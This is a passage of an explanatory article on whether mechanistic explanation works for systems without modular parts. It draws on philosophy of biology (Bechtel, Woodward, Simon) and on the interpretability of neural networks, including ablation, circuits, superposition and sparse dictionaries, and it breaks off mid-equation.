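# Mechanistic explanation of systems without modular parts

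## What a mechanistic explanation asks of a system's parts

A mechanistic explanation accounts for a system's behaviour in terms of its parts, what they do and how they are organised. Biologists explain how the heart pumps blood by describing chambers that contract and valves that block the return flow, and neuroscientists try to explain memory and vision in the same way. More recently, researchers have looked for mechanisms inside trained neural networks. The approach suits systems whose parts each have a separate function. But genes, brain regions and the components of a neural network often alter one another's contributions, and some may take over when others fail. Philosophers disagree about whether such systems have parts in the sense the approach needs, and about what could replace a mechanism in the explanation if they do not.

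James Watt's centrifugal governor, which kept steam engines running at a steady speed, is a good first example because it has so few parts. Describing how they work together is enough to give a mechanistic explanation. The engine's flywheel turns a spindle, and two hinged arms hang from the spindle and swing outwards as it turns faster. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve. When the engine runs too fast, the arms rise and the valve begins to close, so less steam reaches the engine and it slows down. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens again, letting in more steam.

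In *Dynamics and Decomposition*, the philosopher William Bechtel (1997) used the same device to warn against expecting a system's parts to match a list of tasks. An engineer who set out to control an engine's speed might begin with such a list: measure the speed, compare it with the target, and work out a correction. The governor's parts do not correspond to those tasks. Its arms simply respond to centrifugal force, and it takes a further step to see that their angle carries information about speed in a form that can work a valve. No part does the comparing, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that the governor has no parts.

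Organisation matters as much as the parts do. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a mantle clock with a pile of sand. The pile's mass is the sum of the masses of its grains and stays the same however they are arranged, but rearranging the clock's gears stops it. Philosophers call the sandpile an aggregate and reserve "mechanism" for things like the clock.

### Decomposition and localization

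*Discovering Complexity* (Bechtel and Richardson, 1993) describes two linked strategies that life scientists use to find a system's parts. Decomposition means dividing the system into component parts, or its activity into component operations. Localization means assigning an operation to a part.

The two kinds of decomposition often come from different people. Biochemists broke down the cell's extraction of energy from food into a series of chemical reactions, while microscopists broke down the cell into membranes and compartments. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation*, describe how the reactions were eventually matched to the structures. Glycolysis, the first stage, takes place in the cytoplasm, the citric acid cycle in the inner space of the mitochondrion, and the last stage on the folds of the mitochondrion's inner membrane. A match like this supports both decompositions. For decades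 many biologists suspected that the Golgi apparatus, a structure visible in stained cells, was an artefact of the staining, and George Palade was among those who argued this in 1949. Palade later showed that newly made proteins travel to the Golgi area and collect there for secretion, and this evidence of a function ended serious doubts about the structure's existence.

Most ways of dividing a system into pieces are useless for explaining it. Bechtel and Abrahamsen borrow the philosopher Carl Craver's example of dicing a system into cubes. One could do this to any system, but no cube would do anything that helps to explain the whole.

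First attempts at localization tend to be crude. In 1861 Paul Broca assigned articulate speech to a single area of the frontal cortex, and in 1874 Carl Wernicke divided language into several tasks and assigned them to different areas. Ylikoski points out in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization* that a localization like Broca's gives little understanding even when it is right, because it identifies what produces the effect but not how. Ylikoski also explains that a part need not be one continuous region or serve a single function, and that the processing need not run in a straight line from input to output. But each component's own function must make sense when one studies it in isolation.

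### Near-decomposability

That requirement rests on an assumption about the system's structure, which Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, spelled out in 1962. He called a system nearly decomposable if its subsystems behave almost independently in the short run and affect one another only in aggregate in the long run.

Simon's illustration is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, the temperature varies from cubicle to cubicle. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. A few days later, the whole building is at the same temperature.

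The equations for this are short. If every cubicle needs the same amount of heat to warm by one degree, the temperature *T*ᵢ of cubicle *i* changes at the rate

d*T*ᵢ/d*t* = Σⱼ *r*ᵢⱼ (*T*ⱼ − *T*ᵢ)

where *r*ᵢⱼ measures how easily heat passes between cubicles *i* and *j*. It is large for neighbours in the same room, small for neighbours on either side of a room wall, and zero for cubicles that share no wall. Take two rooms of two cubicles each, with *r* = 1 per hour inside a room and *r* = 0.01 per hour at the one place where the rooms touch. The difference between two cubicles in the same room then halves about every 21 minutes, and the difference between the two room averages about every 69 hours. After the first few hours a single thermometer in each room is enough to predict the rest. Research that maps mental abilities onto brain regions relies on the same picture, according to Bechtel,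 in *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains*: each region does its own processing with little interference, and passes on the result.

The insulation between the rooms also provides a scale for comparing systems. If it is perfect, *r* between rooms is zero and the building is a fully decomposable system, a collection of separate rooms. Bechtel does not count such a system as a mechanism, because nothing in it cooperates with anything else. If the insulation is good but imperfect, the system is nearly decomposable. If the room walls are as thin as the cubicle partitions, the system is non-decomposable. The rooms no longer settle before the building does, so the room averages lose their use and one has to follow every cubicle. Some researchers who model the mind as a dynamical system would put the brain at this end of the scale. Bechtel quotes Guy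 van Orden and a colleague, who wrote in 1997 that every component of such a system contributes to every behaviour of the whole.

Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems would be common, and his main argument compares two watchmakers who each build watches of about 1,000 pieces. One has to place all 1,000 before the watch holds together, while the other first makes stable units of about ten pieces and then combines them. If an interruption comes about once in every hundred steps, the first finishes roughly 44 watches per million attempts, while the second completes a unit nine times out of ten. Simon reasoned that evolution should also get much further with stable units. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, endorse the argument for evolved systems but allow exceptions, such as a regular network of simple nodes, which has no nearly decomposable structure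 between the single node and the whole.

Simon also suggested that complex systems that are not nearly decomposable might largely escape human observation and understanding, because following all their interactions would take more memory and calculation than people have. If so, most of the systems that science has understood so far would be nearly decomposable whether or not such systems are common, so past success is weak evidence about the next system.

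### Intervention and modularity

Near-decomposability concerns how strongly the parts of an undisturbed system interact. Describing what happens to the rest of a system when somebody changes one part also requires an account of causes. Woodward (2013), in *Mechanistic Explanation*, defines causes in terms of interventions. *X* causes *Y*, in given background conditions, if and only if some possible intervention on *X* in those conditions would change the value of *Y* or the probabilities of its values. An intervention is a change to *X* that affects *Y*, if at all, only through *X*. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not produce one, so the barometer does not cause the storm. If doctors in a drug trial give the drug to their healthier patients, this does not count as an intervention, because the patients' good health also affects the outcome independently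 of the drug.

A mechanistic explanation, on this account, starts with an output that depends on an input and fills in the causal links between them. Woodward's example is a contraption in the style of the cartoonist Rube Goldberg, which takes thirteen steps to turn the page of a book. Somebody turns the handle of a toy cash register. The drawer opens and pushes a golf ball off a platform, the falling ball pulls a string that releases a toy bus, and the bus rolls down a ramp and knocks a rubber ball into a funnel. The rubber ball sets off a mousetrap, and the chain continues through a weight, a cup and a wire to a paper basket that pulls the page over.

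If someone cuts the string, the bus stays where it is and the page does not turn. But if someone then pushes the bus down the ramp by hand, everything after that happens as before. Cutting the string destroys the causal rule that linked the golf ball to the bus and leaves the others intact.

This is modularity in Woodward's sense, the degree to which the causal rule for one set of components stays the same when the rules for others change. The condition applies to rules rather than outputs, so the description of the machine in the example is still modular even though every later step lost its usual input. It would not be modular if cutting the string also changed what the mousetrap does when a ball lands on it.

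The condition demands less than people often think. Woodward points out that it comes in degrees. A rule may still hold after some changes elsewhere but not others, or it may change only slightly, so we can ask how modular a description is and under which changes.

Modularity is also a property of a description of a system, not of the system itself. Woodward suggests that a description of the brain in terms of "cognitive judgement" and "emotion" might be far from modular, while a neuron-by-neuron description of the same brain is more modular. So if one way of dividing a system into modular parts fails, that does not show that the system has none.

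Finally, the condition does not require effects to be additive or linear. Woodward imagines a match that lights a fire that boils some water. Striking the match does nothing without oxygen, and oxygen does nothing without the strike, so we cannot add up their separate effects. The description can still be modular. Soaking the match disrupts the rule linking striking and oxygen to ignition, but if the match ignited some other way, it would still light the fire, and the fire would still boil the water. Almost nothing in a cell, a brain or a neural network is additive, so if non-additive effects ruled out modularity, that alone would settle the dispute.

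Definitions of a mechanism differ on whether its parts must be modular. Among those in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), an earlier one by Woodward requires that the rules for each component can be changed independently of the others. The "minimal" definition that many philosophers now use requires only parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for the phenomenon. A thoroughly entangled system could have a mechanism under the minimal definition but not under Woodward's, so some of the disagreement about such systems is about what the word "mechanism" means. Under either definition, people can still disagree about how much an investigator can learn by taking the system apart.

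### Neural networks, ablation and circuit diagrams

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its elementary component, the unit, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum (a common one turns negative sums into zero). Units come in layers, and the outputs of one layer serve as inputs to the next. Training sets the weights automatically. It usually starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts the weights together in whatever direction reduces the network's errors on a set of examples. The network's makers can inspect every weight and know the exact rule for computing with it, but they may still have no idea how the network arrives at an answer. Simon's watchmaker parable also gives little reason to expect modular parts inside the network, since training does not have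 to finish one stable piece before it starts on the next.

Most language models, the networks that produce text, have a design called the transformer. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Every layer computes something from these lists and adds the result back in, so each list is a running sum of everything the layers have contributed so far. Researchers call it the residual stream. Attention heads, of which each layer has several, carry information from one token to another: for each token, a head works out how much weight to give to the tokens before it and brings over a correspondingly weighted mix of their information. Blocks of ordinary units then process each token separately. Leaving out some details, a layer does this to each token's list:

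new sum = old sum + outputs of the attention heads + output of the block of units

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's sum into a score for every possible next token.

Because of the running sum, a component can use whatever any earlier component added. The design therefore does little to isolate components from one another in the way that walls isolate the rooms of Simon's building. How strongly two components actually interact depends on the weights, and finding out takes experiments.

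The basic experiment is ablation, which removes a component or replaces its activity to see what changes. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a high score after the words "The capital of France is". A researcher picks one attention head and replaces its output with zeros, with its average output over many other texts, or with its output on a different sentence. The rest of the network runs as usual, and the researcher records how far the score for "Paris" falls. Woodward counts precisely targeted ablations in neurobiology among the manipulations that come close to true interventions. In a network, a researcher can target an ablation perfectly, changing a single number and nothing else. The choice of replacement still matters, because the later layers may never have received zeros in training, and the score may then fall more because the input is unusual than because the head is missing.

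A researcher can use many such experiments to draw a circuit diagram, a graph of selected components and connections thought to carry out the behaviour. Researchers commonly check the diagram by ablating everything outside it and seeing whether the behaviour survives. Biologists work in much the same way. Woodward describes a diagram of gene regulation in the sea urchin embryo, which Eric Davidson and colleagues made by disrupting genes and drawing an arrow wherever disrupting one gene affected another.

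Each of these arrows describes what happened in a damaged system. Woodward points out that to treat it as a fact about the intact system, an investigator has to assume modularity, meaning that the other components keep working in the same way after the damage. This assumption may not hold for language models, because later components sometimes partly compensate for an ablated one, an effect known as self-repair.

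In one sense, though, a neural network easily passes Woodward's test. Ablating a head leaves every other weight unchanged, and every other component still applies the same formula to whatever input it now gets. Described weight by weight, a network is fully modular. But this description may contain billions of numbers, and Simon expected human understanding to fail in such cases. People want short descriptions, in which, for example, one head finds the country and another supplies its capital. In those descriptions, a component's job may well change when something else in the network changes.

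To be useful, a division of a system into parts must be not only correct but also coarse enough for a person to follow. The parts must interact weakly enough to study one at a time, each must have an identifiable operation, and the rule for each must hold when the others change. Woodward expects mechanistic explanation to become less promising as systems depart from such conditions. Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that neuroscience already contains explanations in which decomposition or localization fails, and that philosophers must either stretch the term "mechanistic" to cover them or accept them as counterexamples. The question is what becomes of mechanistic explanation when no division of a system meets these conditions.

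## The view that mechanistic explanation stops where separable parts stop

One answer is that mechanistic explanation works for some systems but fails as the parts become harder to separate. Woodward makes a careful case for this. He thinks explanations can be more or less mechanistic, with no sharp line between mechanistic explanations and the rest, and that systems whose parts are hard to separate can still be explained. He sets out what the more mechanistic explanations rely on, then argues that the best explanations of some very robust biological systems do without much of it.

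### What mechanistic explanation relies on

Learning the steps inside a system gives us more dependable knowledge than learning only that its input produces its output. In Woodward's page-turning contraption, turning the handle turns the page through thirteen steps. Many things could upset that overall relationship, such as a cut string or a tilted platform, but each step on its own is less easily disrupted. To use invented numbers, if a knock to the table leaves each step working with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the probability that all thirteen still work is 0.95¹³, or about 0.51. Woodward's first condition is therefore that the links between input and output should be more stable than the overall relationship, meaning that they hold under more changes of circumstance.

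His second condition is modularity, which lets us assign each component its own behaviour and expect that behaviour to stay the same in a different setting.

The third is sensitivity to detail, which Woodward calls fine-tunedness. If someone rearranges the pieces of the contraption, or replaces the mousetrap with a sponge, the page does not move. Gene regulation is often just as sensitive, because only certain proteins bind to the region that controls a given gene. An explanation should mention such details because they affect the outcome. By the same reasoning, if we could swap many of the components and rearrange the others without changing the outcome, an accurate list of components and positions would do little to explain it. Woodward rejects the idea that lower-level detail always improves an explanation just because it is more fundamental.

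The condition about stability may not hold for embryos. A simple chain is never more stable than its weakest link, but an embryo may develop normally even when individual steps go wrong. Woodward thinks it a real possibility that the overall course of sea urchin development is more stable than the separate links in Davidson's diagram. If so, he suggests, the diagram may have left out other causal relationships that keep development on course when the ones it shows fail. Whether or not it has, an embryo with this extra stability would not be behaving like a simple machine.

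### Backup parts and distributed robustness

Biologists call a trait robust if it persists when something disturbs the system that produces it. Robustness is common. Geneticists who disable a gene, in what is called a knockout experiment, often see no effect on the organism, even when they know that the gene normally contributes to the trait they are studying. Woodward thinks the implications for mechanistic explanation depend on how the organism maintains the trait, and he takes his main distinction between ways of doing this from the biologist Andreas Wagner.

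In redundancy, a distinct backup takes over when a part fails. If gene G1 stops working, a duplicate or near-duplicate, G2, does its job, much as a reserve system would in an aircraft. Woodward counts this as mechanistic. An investigator can find the backup by disabling G1, varying G2 at the same time and watching the trait. That experiment assumes that disabling G1 doesn't change how G2 affects the trait, so the system is modular, and the details of its arrangement still matter.

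In distributed robustness, many different parts contribute, and the system as a whole absorbs the loss without such a backup. Félix and Wagner (2008), in *Robustness and evolution*, illustrate both kinds with the vulva, the egg-laying organ of a small roundworm. It develops from a row of six cells, three of which normally form the organ. If one of those three is defective, another cell in the row can replace it, which is redundancy. The signals that determine what the cells become show distributed robustness. Two of the worm's genes, *gap-1* and *sli-1*, both restrain the signal that makes a cell join the vulva, but they act on different molecules at different steps. A worm that lacks only one of these genes still develops a normal pattern of cells, but if it lacks both, too many cells join.

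This second case would also pass Woodward's test for a backup. Disabling one gene and then varying the other would produce an effect, although neither gene is a copy of the other or does the same job. To tell the two kinds of robustness apart, an investigator therefore has to know what each gene does as well as what happens when both are missing.

Distributed robustness also need not break modularity. Blocking one pipe in a plumbing system sends more water through the others, but each of them still obeys the same rule relating pressure to flow. Cells can also reroute flow when one path is blocked. Blank, Kuepfer and Sauer (2005), in *Large-scale 13C-flux analysis reveals mechanistic principles of metabolic network robustness*, traced labelled carbon through yeast mutants that each lacked one metabolic gene. A mutant without *ZWF1* could no longer use one branch of a pathway that supplies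 building materials for the cell, and it compensated by running the other branch in reverse. The direction of a reversible reaction depends on concentrations, so the enzymes in that branch may have followed the same rules as before. The compensation was far from complete, since the mutant grew at 38% of the normal rate on a medium with few nutrients.

Biologists disagree about which kind of robustness is more common. Wagner argued from large-scale gene deletion studies, and from how duplicate genes diverge in function, that distributed robustness matters at least as much as gene redundancy. Blank and colleagues reached a different result for yeast growing on glucose. About half of the seemingly harmless knockouts removed genes that the cell was not using under those conditions. The remaining 207 mutants survived the loss of a reaction in use, with duplicate genes accounting for 75% of these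 cases and alternative pathways for 25%. The result covers one organism on one diet, but it means that a harmless knockout is weak evidence of a system without separable parts, since the gene may be idle or have a duplicate.

### Gene networks, spindles and bacteria

Woodward's clearest picture of a failure of modularity comes from the biologist Ralph Greenspan, who drew a small hypothetical gene network before and after a knockout. In the second drawing, the loss of one gene has reorganised the whole network, changing or removing links between other genes and creating new ones. If real networks did this, an investigator who disabled one gene at a time and drew an arrow for every effect would be studying a different network each time, and the combined diagram might not describe the intact one. Greenspan assumed the reorganisation and did not measure it, so his drawings illustrate a failure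 of modularity but are not evidence that one occurs.

Before a cell divides, it builds a spindle, a structure of fibres that pulls the two sets of chromosomes apart. Woodward follows the philosopher John Dupré, who describes many pathways that contribute to the spindle at once, with none serving only as a backup, and that continually modify one another. If something disrupts one pathway, the others continue and a normal spindle still forms.

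Dupré proposes to explain this with a basin of attraction, an idea from the mathematics of systems that change over time. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom. The shape of the bowl explains why it comes to rest there, whatever its starting point or route. Similarly, a cell may form a spindle from a great many combinations of chemical conditions. The explanation concerns the whole range of conditions and does not assign each pathway its own behaviour. Woodward mentions an experiment with a similar lesson, in which Sui Huang and colleagues set cells on different courses of gene expression. The courses diverged at first and then converged on the same type of cell. The researchers modelled that type as the bottom of a bowl in a space of 2,773 dimensions.

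A basin of attraction explains why a spindle forms despite disturbances, but not what the fibres consist of or how they attach to a chromosome. Dupré's argument does not rule out mechanistic answers to those questions, and Woodward suspects that the two kinds of explanation often complement each other. So the example shows at most that mechanistic explanation cannot answer one question about the spindle.

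His third example is chemotaxis, the way bacteria swim towards food. A bacterium responds when the concentration of an attractant changes, but goes back to moving as it did before if the new concentration stays steady. This return is called exact adaptation, and biologists have proposed two models of it.

In both models, the enzyme CheR attaches small chemical groups to the receptors that detect the attractant, which makes the receptors more active. In the first model, adaptation depends on a precise balance between several chemical quantities, and a modest change in the amount of CheR destroys it. Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler proposed the second model in 1997. There, CheR attaches groups at a constant rate, and the number of active receptors adjusts until groups come off at the same rate. In simplified form,

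d*m*/d*t* = *r* − *kA*

where *m* is the number of attached groups, *A* the number of active receptors, *r* the rate at which CheR attaches groups, and *k* the rate at which each active receptor loses them. The system settles when *A* = *r*/*k*, and the concentration of attractant appears nowhere in that result.

Suppose *r* is 10 groups per second and *k* is 0.1. The system then rests with 100 active receptors. If a burst of attractant switches off 40 of them, only 6 groups per second come off while 10 go on. The groups build up and make the receptors more active until 100 are active again. If we double the rate of attachment, the resting number becomes 200, but the system still returns to it exactly after every disturbance.

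Experiments support the second model, although someone who expected a cell to work like a clock would have predicted the first. Even so, the second model is a weak example of a system beyond mechanistic explanation. Woodward grants that it has components, such as receptors and enzymes, and that stable rules describe how they interact. The systems biologist Uri Alon, from whom Woodward takes the example, calls it a mechanism. The model also depends on some details. The amounts of the enzymes can vary, but the arrangement has to stay the same. For example, if receptors lost their groups at the same rate whether they were active or not, the term *kA* would no longer keep the number of active receptors steady.

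Only the spindle comes close to lacking everything Woodward thinks mechanistic explanation relies on. Greenspan's network lacks modularity but is imaginary, and the bacterium mainly lacks fine-tuned quantities.

### One rhythm from many circuits

The third condition, sensitivity to detail, is the easiest to test by brute force. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) tested it this way in simulations of a small circuit in the lobster's nervous system that produces the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern of signals to the stomach muscles. Three types of neuron fire in bursts in a fixed order: the pacemaker, a neuron called LP, and then the PY neurons. Every connection in the circuit is inhibitory. The pacemaker silences the other neurons, which fire on the rebound when the inhibition ends.

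The researchers reduced the circuit to three model neurons and seven connections. They prepared five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, each of which behaved like a real neuron of its type, for a total of 150 combinations. Each connection could take one of five or six strengths, from zero up to a level that almost completely controls the receiving neuron, which gave 135,000 combinations of strengths. The researchers simulated every combination of neurons with every combination of strengths, 20,250,000 circuits in all.

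In 4,047,375 of the circuits, or 20%, the neurons burst in the right order. For a stricter test, the researchers measured 15 features of the rhythm in 99 lobsters, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst, and kept only circuits that fell within two standard deviations of the average on all 15. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2%. These still included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven connections still took every strength from zero to the maximum. The exception was the connection from LP to PY, which was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the successful circuits. This connection is also weak in real lobsters.

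Many different circuits still qualified when the researchers tightened the standard further. They picked three successful circuits, one fast, one medium and one slow, and looked for others within 10% of each on every feature. They found 534, 633 and 207 such circuits, respectively, and most of the connections still varied across their full range.

Most of the connections, then, do not need a particular strength for the rhythm to occur. A textbook that explained the rhythm by listing the strengths found in one lobster would include many values that another lobster could do without, and averages over many lobsters might describe a circuit that does not work. This supports Woodward's point about detail. But almost 98% of the circuits failed the stricter test, so the combination of values matters. Prinz and colleagues concluded that the output depends on correlated values of many properties,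 where a change in one can make up for a change in another.

Every simulated circuit is modular by construction, because changing the strength of one connection leaves the rules for the other connections and the neurons unchanged. The simulations therefore give no support to the idea that the circuit lacks separable parts. We can explain any one of the circuits in ordinary mechanistic terms. For example, PY fired before LP in some of the failures, and the researchers traced this to LP receiving mostly slow inhibition from the pacemaker while PY received mostly fast inhibition. But we can't infer the mechanism in one animal from the mechanism in another. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* notes that disturbing circuits with the same rhythm, for instance by injecting current, can reveal differences that are hidden during normal activity.

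### The stronger claim about neuroscience

Silberstein and Chemero go further than Woodward. They argue that decomposition and localization define mechanistic explanation, and that some explanations in systems neuroscience, which studies networks of neurons and brain regions, meet neither condition in any non-trivial sense. Woodward's view allows such explanations to be somewhat mechanistic, whereas Silberstein and Chemero give defenders of mechanism a choice between stretching the term and accepting counterexamples.

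In a follow-up that he wrote alone, Silberstein argues that mechanistic explanation faces a problem whether or not it requires decomposition and localization. If it does, it often fails for complex biological systems, because what a part does depends on its context and on constraints from the whole. He denies that this is merely a by-product of describing the brain as a network. If mechanistic explanation does not require decomposition and localization, he sees little left to distinguish it from any other causal or dynamical explanation, since what made it special was that it explained a whole by its components.

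The argument is weakest where it infers that a system cannot be decomposed because its parts depend on context. A part can behave differently in different surroundings and still follow a single rule, if the rule includes those surroundings. Woodward's match lights only when oxygen is present, and we can easily treat it as a part. The argument gets stronger as the rule has to include more of the surroundings. If the effect of one brain region depended on the state of every other region, we could still write down a rule for it, but nobody could learn that rule by studying the region alone, and dividing the brain into regions would no longer make it easier to understand. Showing that context matters does not establish how much context the rules need, which has to be measured case by case.

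Bechtel and Richardson had already considered systems like this in *Discovering Complexity*, where they discussed connectionist networks, the forerunners of today's neural networks. A unit in such a network need not perform any recognisable part of the network's task, so an investigator cannot explain the network by dividing the task into subtasks and assigning each to a unit. The investigator has to look at how the whole network is organised. Bechtel and Richardson still called such a system a mechanism, of an emergent kind. So two of the leading defenders of mechanism chose the first of Silberstein and Chemero's options, stretching the term, well before Silberstein and Chemero set them out.

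### Motion detectors in the retina

Anderson's *Beyond Componential Constitution in the Brain* describes starburst amacrine cells, neurons in the retina whose branches spread out from the cell body in all directions. Each branch responds most to movement along it from the cell body to the tip, so a branch that points right detects movement to the right.

Several things produce this preference. Neurons called bipolar cells pass signals from the light-sensitive layer to the branch in spatial order, so a spot moving along the branch triggers inputs that reinforce one another. Neighbouring starburst cells inhibit each other, and this inhibition starts later and lasts longer than the excitation. Excitation reaches the branch first when the spot moves outward, but inhibition from a neighbour is already present when it moves inward. Calcium channels in the branch also amplify the response.

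On Anderson's reading of the standard account, a mechanism's components are smaller parts of the thing whose behaviour they explain. Here, much of the mechanism lies outside the branch, in other cells and in a network many times its size. Anderson therefore separates the system that shows a behaviour from the mechanism responsible for it. He proposes that the mechanism can be an "enabling constraint" on the system, meaning that it changes the relative probabilities of the possible outcomes of the system's activity. Direction-selective ganglion cells, which receive signals from the starburst cells, are a purer example because they appear to have no directional preference of their own. Starburst cells suppress their response to movement in one direction, and the preference disappeared when experimenters removed the starburst cells.

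In *Carving the Brain at its Joints*, Kohler replies that ordinary mechanistic explanation can handle the case if one redraws the boundary of the system. Bechtel and Richardson call such a move reconstituting the phenomena, or revising the description of what needs explaining in light of what one has found. On this view, the branch, its neighbours and the bipolar cells detect direction together as parts of a larger system, and it was a mistake to credit the branch alone.

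Kohler supports this with a reconstruction of the wiring in a mouse retina by a group working with Sebastian Seung. One type of bipolar cell mostly contacts the starburst cell near its body, and another type further out. The near type responds at least 50 milliseconds later. Suppose the delay is exactly 50 milliseconds and a spot of light takes equally long to travel between the two contacts. If the light moves outwards, it reaches the slower cell first, and both signals arrive together. If it moves inwards, it reaches the slower cell second, and the signals arrive 100 milliseconds apart. Neither type of bipolar cell detects direction by itself, and Kohler concludes that only the combination does.

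Anderson had anticipated this argument and objected that the network as a whole has no preferred direction, since the same cells make one branch respond most to rightward movement and another to leftward movement. He also pointed out that the branch still has a preferred direction when drugs block the inhibition from its neighbours. But in his answer to Kohler, *Functional Attributions and Functional Architecture*, he conceded that "Kohler is correct" and that the extension is strictly speaking unnecessary. He added that probably no set of examples ever forces anyone to give up an explanatory framework. He still thinks Kohler's approach has drawbacks, because it assigns functions to larger and vaguer systems and makes mechanism and system coincide by stipulation. He also notes that Seung's group plainly describe the branch as what detects direction.

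The case gives little support to the view that mechanistic explanation stops where separable parts stop. Anderson presents it as a mechanistic explanation throughout, and researchers can identify what every cell, connection and channel in it contributes. The case instead challenges a rule about where the parts of a mechanism may lie. Yet the exchange reveals a danger in defending mechanism by redrawing boundaries. Anyone can rescue localization by enlarging the system until it includes everything that matters, but if the enlarged system is most of the brain, we learn very little from the localization.

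### How much of the dispute is about a word

Woodward calls his narrow use of "mechanistic" largely a terminological convention, and would not seriously object if someone applied the word to all of his examples. The convention is useful because if every explanation in biology counts as mechanistic, one cannot ask where mechanistic explanation reaches its limits. Bechtel counts some explanations from dynamical systems theory as mechanistic, while Carl Craver uses a narrower notion. Craver might agree with Woodward that such cases are not mechanistic, but he would add that they are not explanations either.

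Some of the disagreement is only about the word "mechanism". Woodward calls the second model of chemotaxis less mechanistic and Alon calls it a mechanism, but they describe the same enzymes doing the same things. Anderson and Kohler likewise agree on which cells make a starburst branch prefer one direction. Silberstein's dilemma depends heavily on the word, because it starts from a definition that his opponents can reject.

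Greenspan's drawings raise the empirical question of whether a knockout in a given system rewires the links between other genes, and how far the rewiring spreads. Woodward also regards it as an empirical question whether a modular description explains a given system best. One failed diagram is not enough to show that none does, because a different description of the same system may be more modular. If a knockout changed the links in a diagram of genes, a fuller diagram that also included whatever controls those links might still hold after the same knockout.

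## The view that neural networks have parts, but not the obvious ones

Many researchers who study neural networks accept that a diagram of single units or attention heads often explains little. They conclude that the diagram divides the network in the wrong places. They think that with better parts, mechanistic explanation could work for a language model much as it does for a cell.

### What counts as a component

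Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms. They treat any unit or structure that serves a specific function in the system as a component, whether or not the designers specified it. A component could be a group of neurons (a network's elementary units) spread over several layers, or a pattern of activity across many neurons.

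Their main example comes from InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Chris Olah and colleagues found that a group of neurons in its first five layers detects curves. For each neuron, they generated an image that made it respond as strongly as possible. They sorted the neurons into families by what these images showed, then traced the connections between families. The earliest neurons detect simple edge-like patterns, later ones combine these into lines and short curves, and the last combine those into longer curves. To check whether the neurons were recognising particular curved objects, the researchers also tested them on artificial curves, and found that fill and colour didn't affect their responses. Finally, one of the researchers set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow the same steps, and its curve detectors responded much like the originals.

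The curve circuit has about 50,000 weights, but a few sentences describe what it does. This is good evidence that training can produce a part that nobody designed. It is weaker evidence that networks contain new kinds of parts, because the circuit's pieces are still neurons, sorted into groups.

Kästner and Crook also answer the objection that neural networks cannot be decomposed. They consider decomposability a matter of degree, and think that only a serious attempt can show how decomposable a given network is. They add, following the philosopher Carlos Zednik, that new methods keep widening the range of systems that people can usefully decompose. That is reasonable, but it means that defenders of the view can always blame a failed search for parts on the methods. Some result should therefore count against the view, and van Orden's description of a non-decomposable system suggests one. If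 every component contributes to every behaviour, researchers should need almost all of a network's components to account for almost any output, however they choose the components.

*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza 2026) lists neurons, layers, circuits and activation patterns as possible components. To qualify, a pattern has to be robust, help to sustain the network's behaviour, and serve the purposes of whoever wants the explanation. Single neurons often don't qualify, because their arithmetic viewed in isolation does not show what they contribute. Kathleen Creel (2020) doubted that a map of a network's subcomponents would help much, since neurons are so tiny, simple and numerous. Rabiza replies that the map can show things larger than neurons. He also considers whether a network is a mechanism at all, since it is a mathematical object that can run on many kinds of hardware.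 He answers that we can define the parts of a computing mechanism by what they do with the numbers, just as we can describe the parts of a Turing machine, an idealised computer, without building one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take the components to be features, the variables that the network computes with. Features are generally neither neurons nor weights, so researchers have to posit them and look for evidence, as physicists did with subatomic particles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that features are real by adapting a well-known argument that the success of our best scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were not roughly true. They think an explanation probably describes a network's real variables if it correctly predicts the network's internal activity at every layer and the effects of intervening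 on that activity. They also argue that each network has a single ideal explanation. This claim is stronger than Rabiza's because it implies that the parts don't depend on the investigator's purposes.

### Why neurons, heads and layers fail

The case against the obvious parts is mostly empirical, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reviews it. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several different kinds of input. Attention heads have the same problem. Layers are too coarse, and some representations may be spread over more than one layer.

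A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has numbers to represent them with. This is possible if each feature is rarely present. Suppose that a network has only two numbers for three features. We can picture the two numbers as a point on a plane, and the features as three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

*d*₁ = (1, 0), *d*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), *d*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

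If only the first feature is present, the network's activity is (1, 0). Measuring this activity along each arrow gives 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for the other two, and a rule that turns negative numbers into zero removes the false readings. If the first two features occur together, both readings fall to 0.5, so the scheme works well only if features rarely occur together. Each arrow represents one feature, but the first number in the activity changes with all three, so it has no single simple meaning.

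The same difficulty affects single weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, an article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, calls weights the most natural global components of a network, because a weight describes the direct effect of one unit on another in every context. But if the neurons at each end contribute to several features, and to different ones in different contexts, we cannot tell what the connection is for from its weight alone.

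### Sparse dictionaries

If features are directions, researchers can search for the directions. The most popular method is sparse dictionary learning. Researchers record a network's activity *x* at some point on a great many inputs and train a small second network to rebuild it from a long list of candidate directions. In a common version,

*f* = max(0, *Ex* + *b*) and *x̂* = *Df*

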